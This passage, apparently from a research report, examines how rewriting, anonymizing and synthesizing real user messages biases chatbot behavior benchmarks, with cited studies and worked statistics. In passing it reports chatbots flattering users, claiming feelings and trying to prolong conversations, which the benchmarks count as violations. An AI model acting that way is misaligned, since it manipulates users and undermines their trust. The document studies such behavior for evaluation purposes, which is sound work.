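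Annotators in the study read 100 rewrites and found that the rewriter had made assumptions in 74. They rated the assumptions very plausible in about two thirds of those cases. Examples include assuming that the user had Excel 2016 or wanted a step-by-step guide. Such guesses may help the user, but in a benchmark they replace the user's vague question with one that is easier to answer well.

The annotators thought 74% of the rewrites kept the user's intent well and 21% kept it "somewhat". Most of the failures were in creative writing, where some users had asked for sexual or otherwise inappropriate material. The rewriter often turned these messages into acceptable requests with a different aim. An evaluator studying how chatbots handle inappropriate requests would lose the messages they needed, and the replies to the rewrites would make the chatbot look well behaved.

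### Politeness and emotion

Studies of politeness mostly measure whether a model answers exam-style questions correctly, and their results conflict. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 questions in five tones. It answered 80.8% correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference equivalent to only two questions.

A larger test found almost no difference in scores between tones, at least among courteous ones. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten runs per tone on 570 questions. GPT-4o averaged 88.6% with sycophantic prompts, 88.5% with very polite ones and 88.7% with polite ones. The ten very polite runs alone ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%, a much wider spread than the gap between the three averages.

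Rudeness had the opposite effect in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), which tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Accuracy was lower with very rude prompts in 27 of 36 comparisons. Only a few differences were statistically significant, including drops of about 3 points on philosophy questions for the GPT and Llama models. Gemini's accuracy varied less. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes raises performance on a question and sometimes lowers it, with no good way to tell in advance.

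Effects look larger when the measure is the quality of a whole reply. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Kumar (2026) scored 22,500 replies in three languages on eight qualities, including depth, clarity and toxicity. Polite prompts improved the average by up to 11%, but the effect varied with the language and the model. That variation distorts a comparison between models more than a uniform 11% gain would.

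*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports tests that put an emotional sentence before questions on reasoning, medicine, reading, common sense and social situations. Accuracy mostly changed very little, and only slightly more when the emotion was stronger. The effects were clearest on the social tasks. Emotion is irrelevant to the answer to a logic puzzle, but it is part of what a chatbot should respond to in a message about a missing husband. The small effects on puzzles therefore give little reassurance that changing a message's emotional tone won't affect tests of social behavior.

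### Which way tidying biases a test

Tidying user messages probably raises scores on capability tests, mainly because rewriters fill in what the user left out. The coding experiment directly measured the value of that missing information. Cleaner spelling may also help, since typing errors lowered accuracy in the medical cases. This is still an inference about tidying, because these experiments mostly roughened or shortened clean text. Zhang and Yu did tidy real messages and saw a small loss, so tidying could lower scores when a rewriter blurs what the user meant.

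Tidying probably lowers the rate at which a chatbot claims feelings or encourages attachment, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. This inference is weaker because it rests on models' tendency to match the user's wording and on the greater effect of emotion in social tasks. None of the experiments above counted claims of feeling before and after tidying. A targeted rewrite raises the rate instead. If it also makes the message more formal, the measured rate could end up either too high or too low.

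The effect of rewriting is harder to predict when a benchmark tests whether a chatbot notices distress. The tidied message about the missing man has fewer signs of distress, so a chatbot might miss the distress more often. Another rewriter might have written "I feel frightened and guilty", which states outright what the user only implied and would make the test easier.

An evaluator could settle much of this by making small changes to original user messages that are emotional. Simple rule-based changes, such as adding capitals or removing repeated question marks, are the best place to start because they can't introduce a model's style or guesses.

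Users could provide paraphrases themselves. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) identified 24,291 groups of WildChat story requests in which people edited a prompt and resent it. The labeled edits include 15,586 that changed the wording but not the story's content. Researchers could use these to measure how much a model's behavior varies when a person rewords a prompt, but they come only from fiction requests at least 20 words long.

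## What removing personal details changes, and whether it protects anyone

Anonymizing a message can change how a model replies, which distorts the measurement, and it can still leave the author identifiable. Reducing one problem tends to worsen the other, because details that help a model understand a message also help a stranger work out who sent it.

### Four methods on one message

The first row of the table is an invented message. The other rows show the same message after redaction (deleting details), generalization, pseudonymization, and style removal (keeping the facts but not the author's way of writing).

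| Version | Text | What a model can no longer infer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | im 15 n live w my nan in whitby. dan from the cafe says he'll drive me to york sat night but nan cant stand danny, idk what to tell her lol | |
| Redaction | im [removed] n live w my [removed] in [removed]. [removed] from the cafe says he'll drive me to [removed] sat night but [removed] cant stand [removed], idk what to tell her lol | The user's age, the places, who "her" is, and whether the driver is the person she dislikes |
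| Generalization | im a teenager n live w a relative in a small town. a friend from the cafe says he'll drive me to a city sat night but my relative cant stand a friend of mine, idk what to tell her lol | Whether the user is 13 or 19, how far the drive is, and whether the two friends are the same person |
| Pseudonymization | im 16 n live w my nan in filey. tom from the cafe says he'll drive me to hull sat night but nan cant stand tommy, idk what to tell her lol | The true age and places, though the situation is much the same |
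| Style removal | I am 15 and live with my grandmother in Whitby. Dan from the cafe has offered to drive me to York on Saturday night, but she dislikes Danny, and I do not know what to tell her. | How casually the user writes, and the hint of nerves in "lol" |

A chatbot should be more careful with a 15-year-old whose grandmother distrusts the driver than with a 25-year-old in the same position. Once the user's age is redacted, a benchmark made from the message can't show whether the chatbot would have noticed the risk.

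Pseudonymization preserves the most information, but only if the rewriter understands the message. If Dan becomes Tom and Danny becomes Pete, the reader can no longer tell that the driver is the person the grandmother dislikes. If the user's age changes from 15 to 19, the user becomes an adult. Some tools avoid inventing details by using numbered labels such as PERSON-1 and PLACE-2. These labels keep people and places distinct, but they hide what a reader could infer from a name or a town.

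### What the task needs

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how much performance drops when numbered labels replace personal details. They ran five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without the labels. Before scoring, they replaced any labels in the replies with the original details. Scores fell more for the stronger models, which the researchers take as a sign that these models rely more on specific names and places.

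That conclusion depends heavily on one benchmark, RGB, in which models answer questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o mini's score on it fell from 80% to 32%. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Loss over all eleven benchmarks | Loss without RGB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 2.2 |
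| Gemma-2-27B | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Teuken-7B | 2.3 | 0.3 |

If RGB is excluded, four of the five models lose about the same amount. The fifth, Teuken-7B, scored close to zero on two of the benchmarks even with the original text, so its scores there could barely fall. All five models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether today's strongest models are more sensitive to anonymization.

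On MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems that includes murder mysteries, GPT-4o mini scored 70% with numbered labels, 58% with generalization and 52% with redaction. A mystery is hard to solve when every suspect has the same label. Deußer and colleagues acknowledge that scoring may explain part of the gap, because they could turn numbered labels in answers back into names but couldn't do this with generic markers. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no clear difference.

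Some of the losses came from the software replacing words that were not personal details. In a question about solar eclipses, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with place labels, and the model then chose the wrong answer. In a medical question, it replaced three of the four possible answers with product labels. A better tool would have kept these words, so the measured loss from anonymization includes the effect of this tool's mistakes.

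In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) found that removing personal details barely lowered performance on two tasks. For one, they trained three small models to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. On the original documents, the models scored between 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. With names, dates, places and organizations masked, they scored between 0.82 and 0.86.

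The number of personal details does not explain why the two studies disagree. The court documents contained 86 on average, and the loss from masking was about the same in the documents with the most details as in the others. Deußer and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the number of details in a question and the size of the loss. MuSR and RGB have similar numbers of names and other details per question (67 and 79), but only RGB scores fell sharply.

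A more likely explanation is that the tasks require different information. Whether a state violated someone's rights rarely depends on the person's name, but the answer to a question about a set of documents is often a name or a date. The two studies also tested different kinds of system. A model trained to choose between two labels can rely on a document's general content, while a chatbot has to write a specific reply.

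By the same reasoning, anonymization should affect some chatbot behaviors much more than others. For example, a chatbot may not treat a 15-year-old as a child if the message no longer gives their age, but it is probably just as likely to flatter the author of a bad poem when the name of their town is removed.

### When the rewriter removes the insults too

A language model asked to remove personal details may also remove other content. In *TAU-EVAL*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on original texts and tested them on anonymized ones. They compared Presidio, a tool that finds and masks names and similar details, with language models that rewrote the whole text. The table shows four of the tasks. Scores for the toxicity and hate speech tasks combine missed cases and false alarms, while scores for the other two are accuracy. Random guessing gets about 50 on each.

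| Task | Original text | Presidio | Gemini Flash 1.5, removing details | Gemini Flash 1.5, removing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 75.6 | 75.7 | 53.2 | 56.9 |
| Is a post hate speech? | 83.0 | 80.0 | 41.6 | 57.7 |
| Is a news story fake? | 98.5 | 97.9 | 77.1 | 58.4 |

On hate speech, Gemini's rewriting cut the score by 41 points, half its original value. Loiseau and colleagues think the likely cause is safety training, which makes language models less likely to reproduce harmful text. The film reviews lost almost nothing, which fits that explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Gemini also removed far more than Presidio did, masking 98% of the personal details in a separate test, compared with 66% for Presidio.

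An evaluator testing how a chatbot responds to abusive users could therefore end up with a benchmark of fairly polite messages. Checking that the rewrites resemble the originals may not reveal the problem. Across the anonymizers in the study, a standard measure of similarity in meaning was almost uncorrelated with the loss on hate speech (0.007, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

### Real prompts and personal style

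Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, tested redaction on real messages to a chatbot. Their dataset, PUPA, contains 901 WildChat prompts with explicit personal details, mainly job and visa applications, financial or company matters, and quoted emails. They gave GPT-4o mini 237 of the prompts and asked a judge model whether each reply was at least as good as the one in the log. The share of replies that passed fell from 88.2% with the original prompts to 77.2% with the redacted ones. The judge's ratings are rough, as people agreed with them only about two thirds of the time in a check of 50 pairs of replies.

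Li and colleagues also had small models write new prompts without the personal details, but some of these left out an essential part of the request. One user had asked a chatbot to reword a text message about a customer's clothes. The new prompt asked for a paraphrase of "the message about a customer's attire" but didn't include the message.

How much anonymizing prompts lowers the quality of the replies depends a great deal on the method. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on PUPA prompts, again using a model to judge reply quality. When GPT-5 revised each prompt repeatedly to defeat a simulated attacker, about 6% of the personal details got through and the quality score was 46.0. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, let only 2% through and scored 79.3. Its instructions came from an automatic search that used 222 example prompts to find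 wording that protected privacy and preserved reply quality. Heavy rewriting can therefore damage a prompt more than is necessary to remove personal details.

Removing style can change a model's output even when the meaning survives. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite tweets to suit 250 Twitter users, based on each user's earlier tweets. Two judge models then compared Claude's version with the user's own tweet, and chose Claude's as more personal to that user 49.7% of the time. When Claude instead worked from an anonymized history in formal prose, this fell to 13.0%, although the judges rated 94.8% of the anonymized histories as having kept their meaning.

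After anonymization, one judge's preference for Claude's version fell from 56.8% to 3.6%, and the other's fell from 42.6% to 22.4%. The anonymization removed cultural references and private details as well as slang, so style alone can't account for the whole effect. Still, the result is a warning for benchmarks in which a chatbot might mirror the user's way of writing, for example by becoming overly familiar with someone who types "lol". The anonymized version would pass a check on meaning but give the chatbot much less to mirror.

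### Good answers and safe behavior

The experiments above measured correct answers, classifier accuracy, reply quality or style imitation. None compared how often a chatbot flattered users, claimed feelings or missed a sign of danger before and after anonymization. Equal answer quality doesn't show that these behaviors stayed the same. A chatbot could answer the redacted message about the drive to York with sensible advice on talking to relatives and get full marks for quality, but the same reply to the original message would overlook the user's age.

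Some indirect evidence suggests that removing personal details can change safety measurements. In the medical experiment described in the previous section, changing gender cues altered the home-care advice, and anonymizers often remove such cues. Missing details can also cause errors in the judge's assessment even when the chatbot behaves normally. OpenAI suspects this happened when its judge flagged fabricated facts in ChatGPT conversations.

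A company could test the effect of removing personal details by comparing results on original messages and their anonymized versions, without publishing either. The judge should see the original details in both cases. Giving the judge the anonymized details in a second run would show how much of the difference comes from the judge.

### Why removing names is not enough

In the best-known failure of anonymization, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 users in August 2006 for researchers to study. It had replaced each username with a number, but within days Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the *New York Times* traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people with her surname.

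Few of her searches would have identified her on their own, but the number made her identifiable by linking them. A consistent pseudonym similarly links everything a user tells a chatbot about the same friend. That consistency also makes pseudonymization good for measurement. An evaluator can limit the risk by keeping invented names consistent within a conversation and choosing new ones for the next, but then can't study how a chatbot treats the same person over several weeks.

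Rewording offers some protection, but less than researchers have assumed. In *Disguising Reddit Sources and the Efficacy of Ethical Research*, Joseph Reagle (2022) examined 22 research reports that quoted Reddit users without naming them, three verbatim and 19 reworded. Using ordinary search services, Reagle traced sources for all three verbatim reports and 11 of the reworded ones. A rewritten WildChat message has the same weakness, because anyone can search the public log for the original. A private ChatGPT conversation is safer from this kind of search, but someone who knows the author may still recognize the story.

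*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no list of things to remove can solve the problem, because whether a passage is private depends on context that software doesn't have. In the invented message, "the cafe" is harmless to most readers, but a colleague of Dan's would know which one. Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentStealth* that casual text can also reveal a person's age, gender, location or marital status without stating them.

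Changing a couple of words is sometimes enough to hide a personal detail. Loiseau and colleagues tested anonymizers on an invented post that mentioned cooking ahead for "busy uni days". An attacking model used the phrase to infer that the post's author had a university education. One anonymizer changed it to "weekdays", which hid the clue and left nearly all the other words unchanged. Two others wrote "school days" and "academic days", and the attacker still guessed correctly. One of these two also reworded much of the rest of the post, making it less faithful to the original but no more private.

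### How much an attacker can recover

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured what information remains after anonymization. Its four-step test simulated an attacker, such as a neighbor or colleague, who already knows a little about the person.

1. A model split each original record into single facts. For WildChat, it worked from a summary of each conversation.
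2. The attacker received three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded.
3. The attacker searched the anonymized records for the one that best matched the three facts.
4. A model compared that record with the original and scored how much of the original information it revealed.

The table gives the results for WildChat. The third column shows how well the anonymized set preserved the original mix of topics. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is as far off as a set with an equal share of every topic. The last column is a model's rating of how coherent the text is, from 1 to 5.

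| Method | Information still recoverable | Topic mix | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 85% | 0.92 | 4.09 |
| Microsoft's Azure tool, masking identifiers | 74% | 0.96 | 3.59 |
| GPT-4o removes details, then paraphrases | 62% | 0.57 | 3.48 |
| GPT-4o guesses personal traits, then removes the clues, three times | 54% | 0.92 | 3.51 |
| New conversations from a model trained on the real ones | 17% | 0.63 | 3.28 |

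The attack recovered 74% after Azure's tool had processed the text, compared with 85% from unchanged text, shown in the first row. It presumably missed the other 15% of the unchanged text because it sometimes picked the wrong record or misjudged a match. The tool therefore removed about an eighth of what the attacker could otherwise have learned. It did find names and addresses, but in a parallel test on medical cases, the details it missed were mostly parts of the patient's story, including symptoms, habits and test results.

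Paraphrasing protected privacy less than the method based on guessing, and it changed the mix of topics far more. An evaluator who paraphrased a random sample of messages could end up with a set that no longer resembles the original sample, which would undo much of the benefit of choosing the messages at random.

This is a demanding test, because most strangers don't know three facts about the author of a message. Xin and colleagues nonetheless regard their results as a minimum, since a better attack might recover more. Protection also lowered accuracy on the medical cases. A small model answered 69% of the questions correctly with the full patient description, 67% after the Azure tool was applied and 62% after the method based on guessing. With no patient description, it still answered 44% correctly.

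### The people who read the filtered messages

Anonymization also has to protect users from the people who work with their messages. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Some of the work trains ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human, both of which social behavior benchmarks also test. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

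According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reviewers can also see, above the conversation, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. It sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live. Like AOL's user numbers, it connects things the person typed on different occasions.

The company filters the text with a model called Privacy Filter. OpenAI warns that the filter "is not an anonymization tool" and describes it as one part of a larger system. In one of OpenAI's tests on specialized text, a score that penalizes both missed details and false alarms rose from 54% to 96% after a little extra training on such text. The filter may therefore perform much worse on kinds of text it has not been trained on.

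Even if a filter made users impossible to identify, someone who tells a chatbot about an affair may not want a contractor to read about it. Constantin notes that European law reflects part of this concern. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, even if a later recipient can't identify them. An evaluator who sends filtered messages to outside annotators can't rely on the filter to remove that duty.

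### Differential privacy and synthetic prompts

Differential privacy replaces guesses about what an attacker knows with a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a company publishes. Let *M* be the process that turns a dataset into a published result, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in only one record. The process is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results:

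P(*M(D)* is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M(D′)* is in *S*) + δ

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, including someone's message can raise the probability of any result by only about 11%, apart from δ. The limit is a factor of about 20 with ε = 3 and nearly 3,000 with ε = 8. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. But if each record is one conversation, the stated ε applies to each conversation separately, and a person who contributed 50 has much weaker protection.

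A company can produce test messages this way by training a language model on real prompts, while limiting how much each prompt can influence the training and adding random noise. The model then writes new prompts. Da Yu and colleagues (2024) used this method to make training prompts in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, partly so that human annotators would not have to read what users had typed. They also filtered the synthetic prompts to bring their mix closer to that of the real ones. Models trained on the result performed about as well as models trained on real prompts, so synthetic prompts can be good training material, but this doesn't show that a model misbehaves equally often on both.

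Later tests of related methods were less encouraging. When Xin and colleagues added differential privacy to their synthetic WildChat conversations at ε = 1,024, which is far too large to give a meaningful guarantee, the recoverable information fell only from 17% to 12%, while coherence dropped from 3.28 to 1.86. At ε = 3, the topic mix scored −0.46, a worse match than giving every topic an equal share. Their generator was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a modern one would probably write much better text. Loiseau and colleagues (2026) instead added randomness while a model paraphrased prompts one at a time. On PUPA, with ε = 100, this method still let through 16% of the personal details and scored 49.1 for reply quality, 30 points below the tuned Qwen model.

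Synthetic prompts also make the effect of rewriting harder to measure. Each one draws on many messages, so the evaluator can't test a model on a prompt and its original and compare the results. The evaluator can only compare the model's average on the synthetic set with its average on real traffic, and can't tell how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from the mix of topics. A company that publishes synthetic prompts could at least report that gap for several of its models, so outsiders know how far to trust the synthetic set.

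## Patterns left by the rewriter and by the rules for keeping rewrites

A rewriter that handles hundreds of messages repeats its habits, such as a usual opening or a typical length, throughout the test. The rules for discarding rewrites also leave patterns, because the messages that are kept have something in common. Researchers call these patterns dataset artifacts when they come from how the items were made rather than from the task itself. Much of the evidence comes from older tests of language understanding, where paid workers wrote the items.

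### Guessing the answer from half the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). To build SNLI, a widely used test of this skill, online workers read photo captions and wrote one sentence of each kind for each caption. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

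Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer, even though the questions should be impossible to answer without the captions. Workers had often used words like "nobody" to write contradictions, and had replaced "dog" with "animal" to write entailed sentences. The worked example in their instructions, which turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", had probably encouraged this.

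Models trained on SNLI seem to have learned the same shortcuts. The best of three strong models scored 93.4% on the items that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the others.

Language models leave even stronger patterns when they write the sentences. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as the human workers. A better half-item classifier scored 72% on the workers' sentences and 86% to 96% on the models'. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A classifier trained only on GPT-4's sentences scored 73% on Llama's, so the models also shared some patterns. All three models are now old, and giving each one a single fixed prompt probably made the repetition worse.

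Many of the telltale words came directly from that prompt. The same kind of copying could affect the targeted rewrites in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, because each prompt to the rewriter contained three of the 322 originals as examples. There were tens of thousands of candidate rewrites, so the same examples must have appeared in many prompts, and phrases from a few real users could easily recur across the rewrites.

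### Recognizing the writer

A small group of workers often writes most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied whether models learn the habits of individual writers. It used MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
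| Number of writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without the writer's ID | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's ID | 56.4% | 55.3% (not significant) | 84.5% |
| Recognition of the most productive writers (1 is perfect) | 0.8 for the top writer | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
| Accuracy on writers absent from training, compared with a random split | 12 to 23 points lower | from 10 points lower to 7 higher | from 5 points lower to 3 higher |

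Much of the difficulty in the last row came from testing on writers whose questions were missing from the training data, though some writers may also ask harder questions. To separate the two effects, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

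The table also shows that a recognizable writer doesn't necessarily harm a benchmark. The model could easily identify the main writers of CommonsenseQA, but knowing who wrote a question didn't help it significantly. In MultiNLI, it struggled to identify the writers, but being given their IDs still helped a little.

A chatbot usually hasn't trained on the benchmark that tests it, so it can't exploit a rewriter's habits the way these models did. But the habits can still affect the result, because the chatbot responds to them directly. If a rewriter often ends messages by asking how the chatbot feels, chatbots will claim feelings more often.

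An evaluator can adapt all of these tests to a rewriter:

- Show a classifier only the first few words of each rewrite. If it can predict which behavior the rewriter was trying to trigger, the rewriter is probably using a formula for each behavior.
- Train a classifier to name the rewriter from the full text.
- Check whether knowing the rewriter helps predict the judge's verdict, among rewrites with the same topic and target behavior.
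- If a company used one model to write training prompts for its chatbot, test the chatbot on rewrites from a different model. Geva and colleagues similarly recommend that the people who write a test should not also write the training data.

### How much the rewriter changed the score

Huang and colleagues assigned their three rewriters at random, which let them compare the results. The table shows how often the tested models broke the benchmark's rules on each rewriter's messages, and how many of each rewriter's candidates passed the check for natural wording.

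| Rewriter | Violation rate on its rewrites | Share that passed the naturalness check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.4% | 36.0% |

The choice of rewriter changed the violation rate by up to 9 points. For comparison, two Qwen3 models, one eight times the size of the other, had rates of 65.1% and 54.9% on the benchmark. If each rewriter supplied about 200 of the 647 rewrites, chance differences between messages would typically produce a gap of around 3 points, so the effect is probably real. It varied between model families. Huang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat the rewriter as an experimental factor by recording it, varying it and reporting its effect.

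The cause is less clear. Gemini may write more provocative messages, or the filters may have kept different kinds of messages from each rewriter. Claude Opus 4.6, which also judged naturalness, rejected its own rewrites most often, so there is no sign that it favored its own style.

Unequal pass rates also change each rewriter's share of the rewrites that pass. If 1,000 candidates from each rewriter had gone through the naturalness check, 39% of those that passed would have come from GPT-5.4 and 27% from Claude Opus 4.6. With these violation rates, the average would be only 0.2 points lower than with equal shares. The shift would be larger if the rewriter with the lowest pass rate also had an unusually high or low violation rate.

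### Small edits that expose artifacts

Researchers also make small changes on purpose to find out whether a model relies on artifacts. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that test creators edit some items by hand so that the correct answer changes. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one example, an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked," and replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. A model that relies on the other words, which stay the same, will probably give the same answer for both versions and get one wrong.

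On ten datasets, models scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items than on the original tests. People scored 0.4 to 7 points lower on the four datasets where the researchers tested them, so the edited items were not much harder in themselves. Most edits took one to three minutes.

An evaluator could apply this to the message from Leeds by changing "i mostly just talk to u at night" to "i mostly just talk to my nan at night". A chatbot might reasonably remind the first user that it is an AI, but it has little reason to remind the second. If it reminds both, it is probably reacting to the general tone and not to what the user said about the chatbot.

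Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a weakness in a model but can't show that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. The edits also depend on who or what makes them. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) compared human and software edits to the same film reviews, and the software changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed.

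*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples to the training data worked no better than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. According to *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), one possible reason is that editors tend to change only some of the features that matter, which can even make the trained model worse.

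The method remained useful for testing for at least a few years. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) found that Flan-T5-11B, a newer model but far weaker than today's, still often got at least one item in a contrast set wrong, except on film reviews.

Gardner and colleagues also warn editors not to look at a model's answers while they work, because the items will drift towards that model's weaknesses. The rules for keeping targeted rewrites cause a similar drift automatically.

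### Keeping only the rewrites that worked

Huang and colleagues kept a rewrite only if at least one of three older models broke the target rule in reply to it. This is selection on the outcome, because the result the benchmark measures also determines which messages enter it. The pass rates for the naturalness check imply that between about 4,700 and 5,700 candidates met this condition, while 23,796 did not. The older models therefore broke the target rule on only 17% to 19% of the rewrites, even though the rewriter wrote them all to provoke a violation.

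This selection raises the score. Suppose a rewriter produces 1,000 messages, most mild and some strongly provocative. A model replies once to each, and the evaluator keeps the messages that triggered the behavior. The same model then answers those messages again.

| | Mild | Provocative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of the behavior per reply | 5% | 60% | 10.5% on average |
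| Rewrites kept | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Expected violations in new replies | 2.25 | 36 | 38.25 (36%) |

Messages survive only if the first reply shows the behavior, so the rate in those replies is 100%. It falls to 36% in the new replies because many messages survived by chance, including most of the 45 mild ones, which probably won't trigger the behavior again. The rate stays above the 10.5% found among all candidates because provocative messages made up a tenth of the candidates but more than half of the survivors.

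In general, if *p* is the chance that a rewrite triggers the behavior and the model's replies are independent, then:

expected rate in new replies = mean of *p*² / mean of *p* = mean of *p* + variance of *p* / mean of *p*

Both means and the variance are over all the candidates. If every rewrite had the same chance of triggering the behavior, the variance would be zero and the excess would disappear in the new replies. The more the rewrites differ in that chance, the more of the excess remains.

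Neither 36% nor 10.5% estimates how often the behavior occurs in real traffic, because the rewriter wrote all 1,000 messages to provoke it. Generating new replies keeps chance in the original replies from skewing the measured rate, but the messages are still the ones the evaluator selected.

Collecting more rewrites under the same rule doesn't remove the pattern either. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple model of biased data collection. Suppose a word appears equally often with each of two answers, but the collector rejects a share *r* of the items that pair the word with the first answer. The second answer then makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining items that contain the word. If *r* is one half, that share is two thirds, however many items the collector gathers.

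The benchmark also selects on the outcome by adding a check for every behavior that any of the three older models showed. If each model shows a behavior in 5% of its replies to a message, the chance that at least one shows it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. So some checks are for behaviors that the message rarely triggers.

### Are the labeling models at a disadvantage?

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model shows the behavior in 10% of its replies to the 1,000 invented rewrites, whether they are mild or provocative. Across all the rewrites, the two models score almost the same, 10.5% for the first and 10% for the second. On the rewrites the evaluator kept, the first model scores 36% and the second still scores 10%. The second model looks far safer only because the evaluator chose which rewrites to keep based on the first model's failures.

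Huang and colleagues checked for this effect. The three models they used for labeling (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) broke the rules in 53.8% of checks, compared with 45.1% for the other models. The researchers expected a gap, and argue that 45.1% is high enough to show that the messages also reveal weaknesses in the other models. Their argument is convincing, since messages that exploited only the quirks of the three labeling models would rarely cause the others to break the rules.

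The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 appears four times in the group of other models, once for each thinking-time setting. Counting it once raises the group's rate to about 47%. The labeling models are also older than many of the others, and older models tend to do worse on this benchmark. Grok 3, which came out in February 2025 and was not used for labeling, broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, more than any of the three labeling models.

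The benchmark's private set of longer conversations gives clearer evidence, although none of its messages were rewritten. Of its 728 checks, 273 exist because ChatGPT broke a rule in the original conversation, and the other 455 come from later labeling by three models. GPT-4o failed 59.0% of the first group and 24.6% of the second, and GPT-4o mini failed 65.9% and 36.7%. No other model had a gap of more than 19 points between the two groups.

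Both are OpenAI models from the period of the log and are the most closely related to ChatGPT, so selecting on ChatGPT's failures probably put them at a disadvantage. Part of the gap may instead come from the behaviors tested, since nearly half of the 273 checks concern attempts to prolong the conversation. GPT-4o itself took part in the later labeling, which shows no such disadvantage for it.

### Reducing these effects

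The easiest remedy is to use several rewriters and report the score for each, provided that the evaluator assigns messages to them at random. If a model's rank changes when one rewriter's messages are left out, the ranking depends on that rewriter. People could also write some of the rewrites.

A source classifier, trained to tell the rewriters apart, can find the habits themselves. A simpler version counts words, using a test that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues apply to answers. Suppose three rewriters produced equal amounts of text, and 50 of the 90 uses of "honestly" come from one of them. The expected share is 1/3 and the observed share is 0.556, so:

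*z* = (0.556 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 90) ≈ 4.5

A value that high is very unlikely to arise by chance, even if the evaluator tests 2,000 different words. But deleting every rewrite that contains "honestly" could create a new pattern. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a researcher removes all the contradictions containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two answers. They suggest balancing such features across the answers instead. For rewrites, an evaluator could ask the other rewriters for more messages in a similar style, then check whether the difference in violation rates shrinks.

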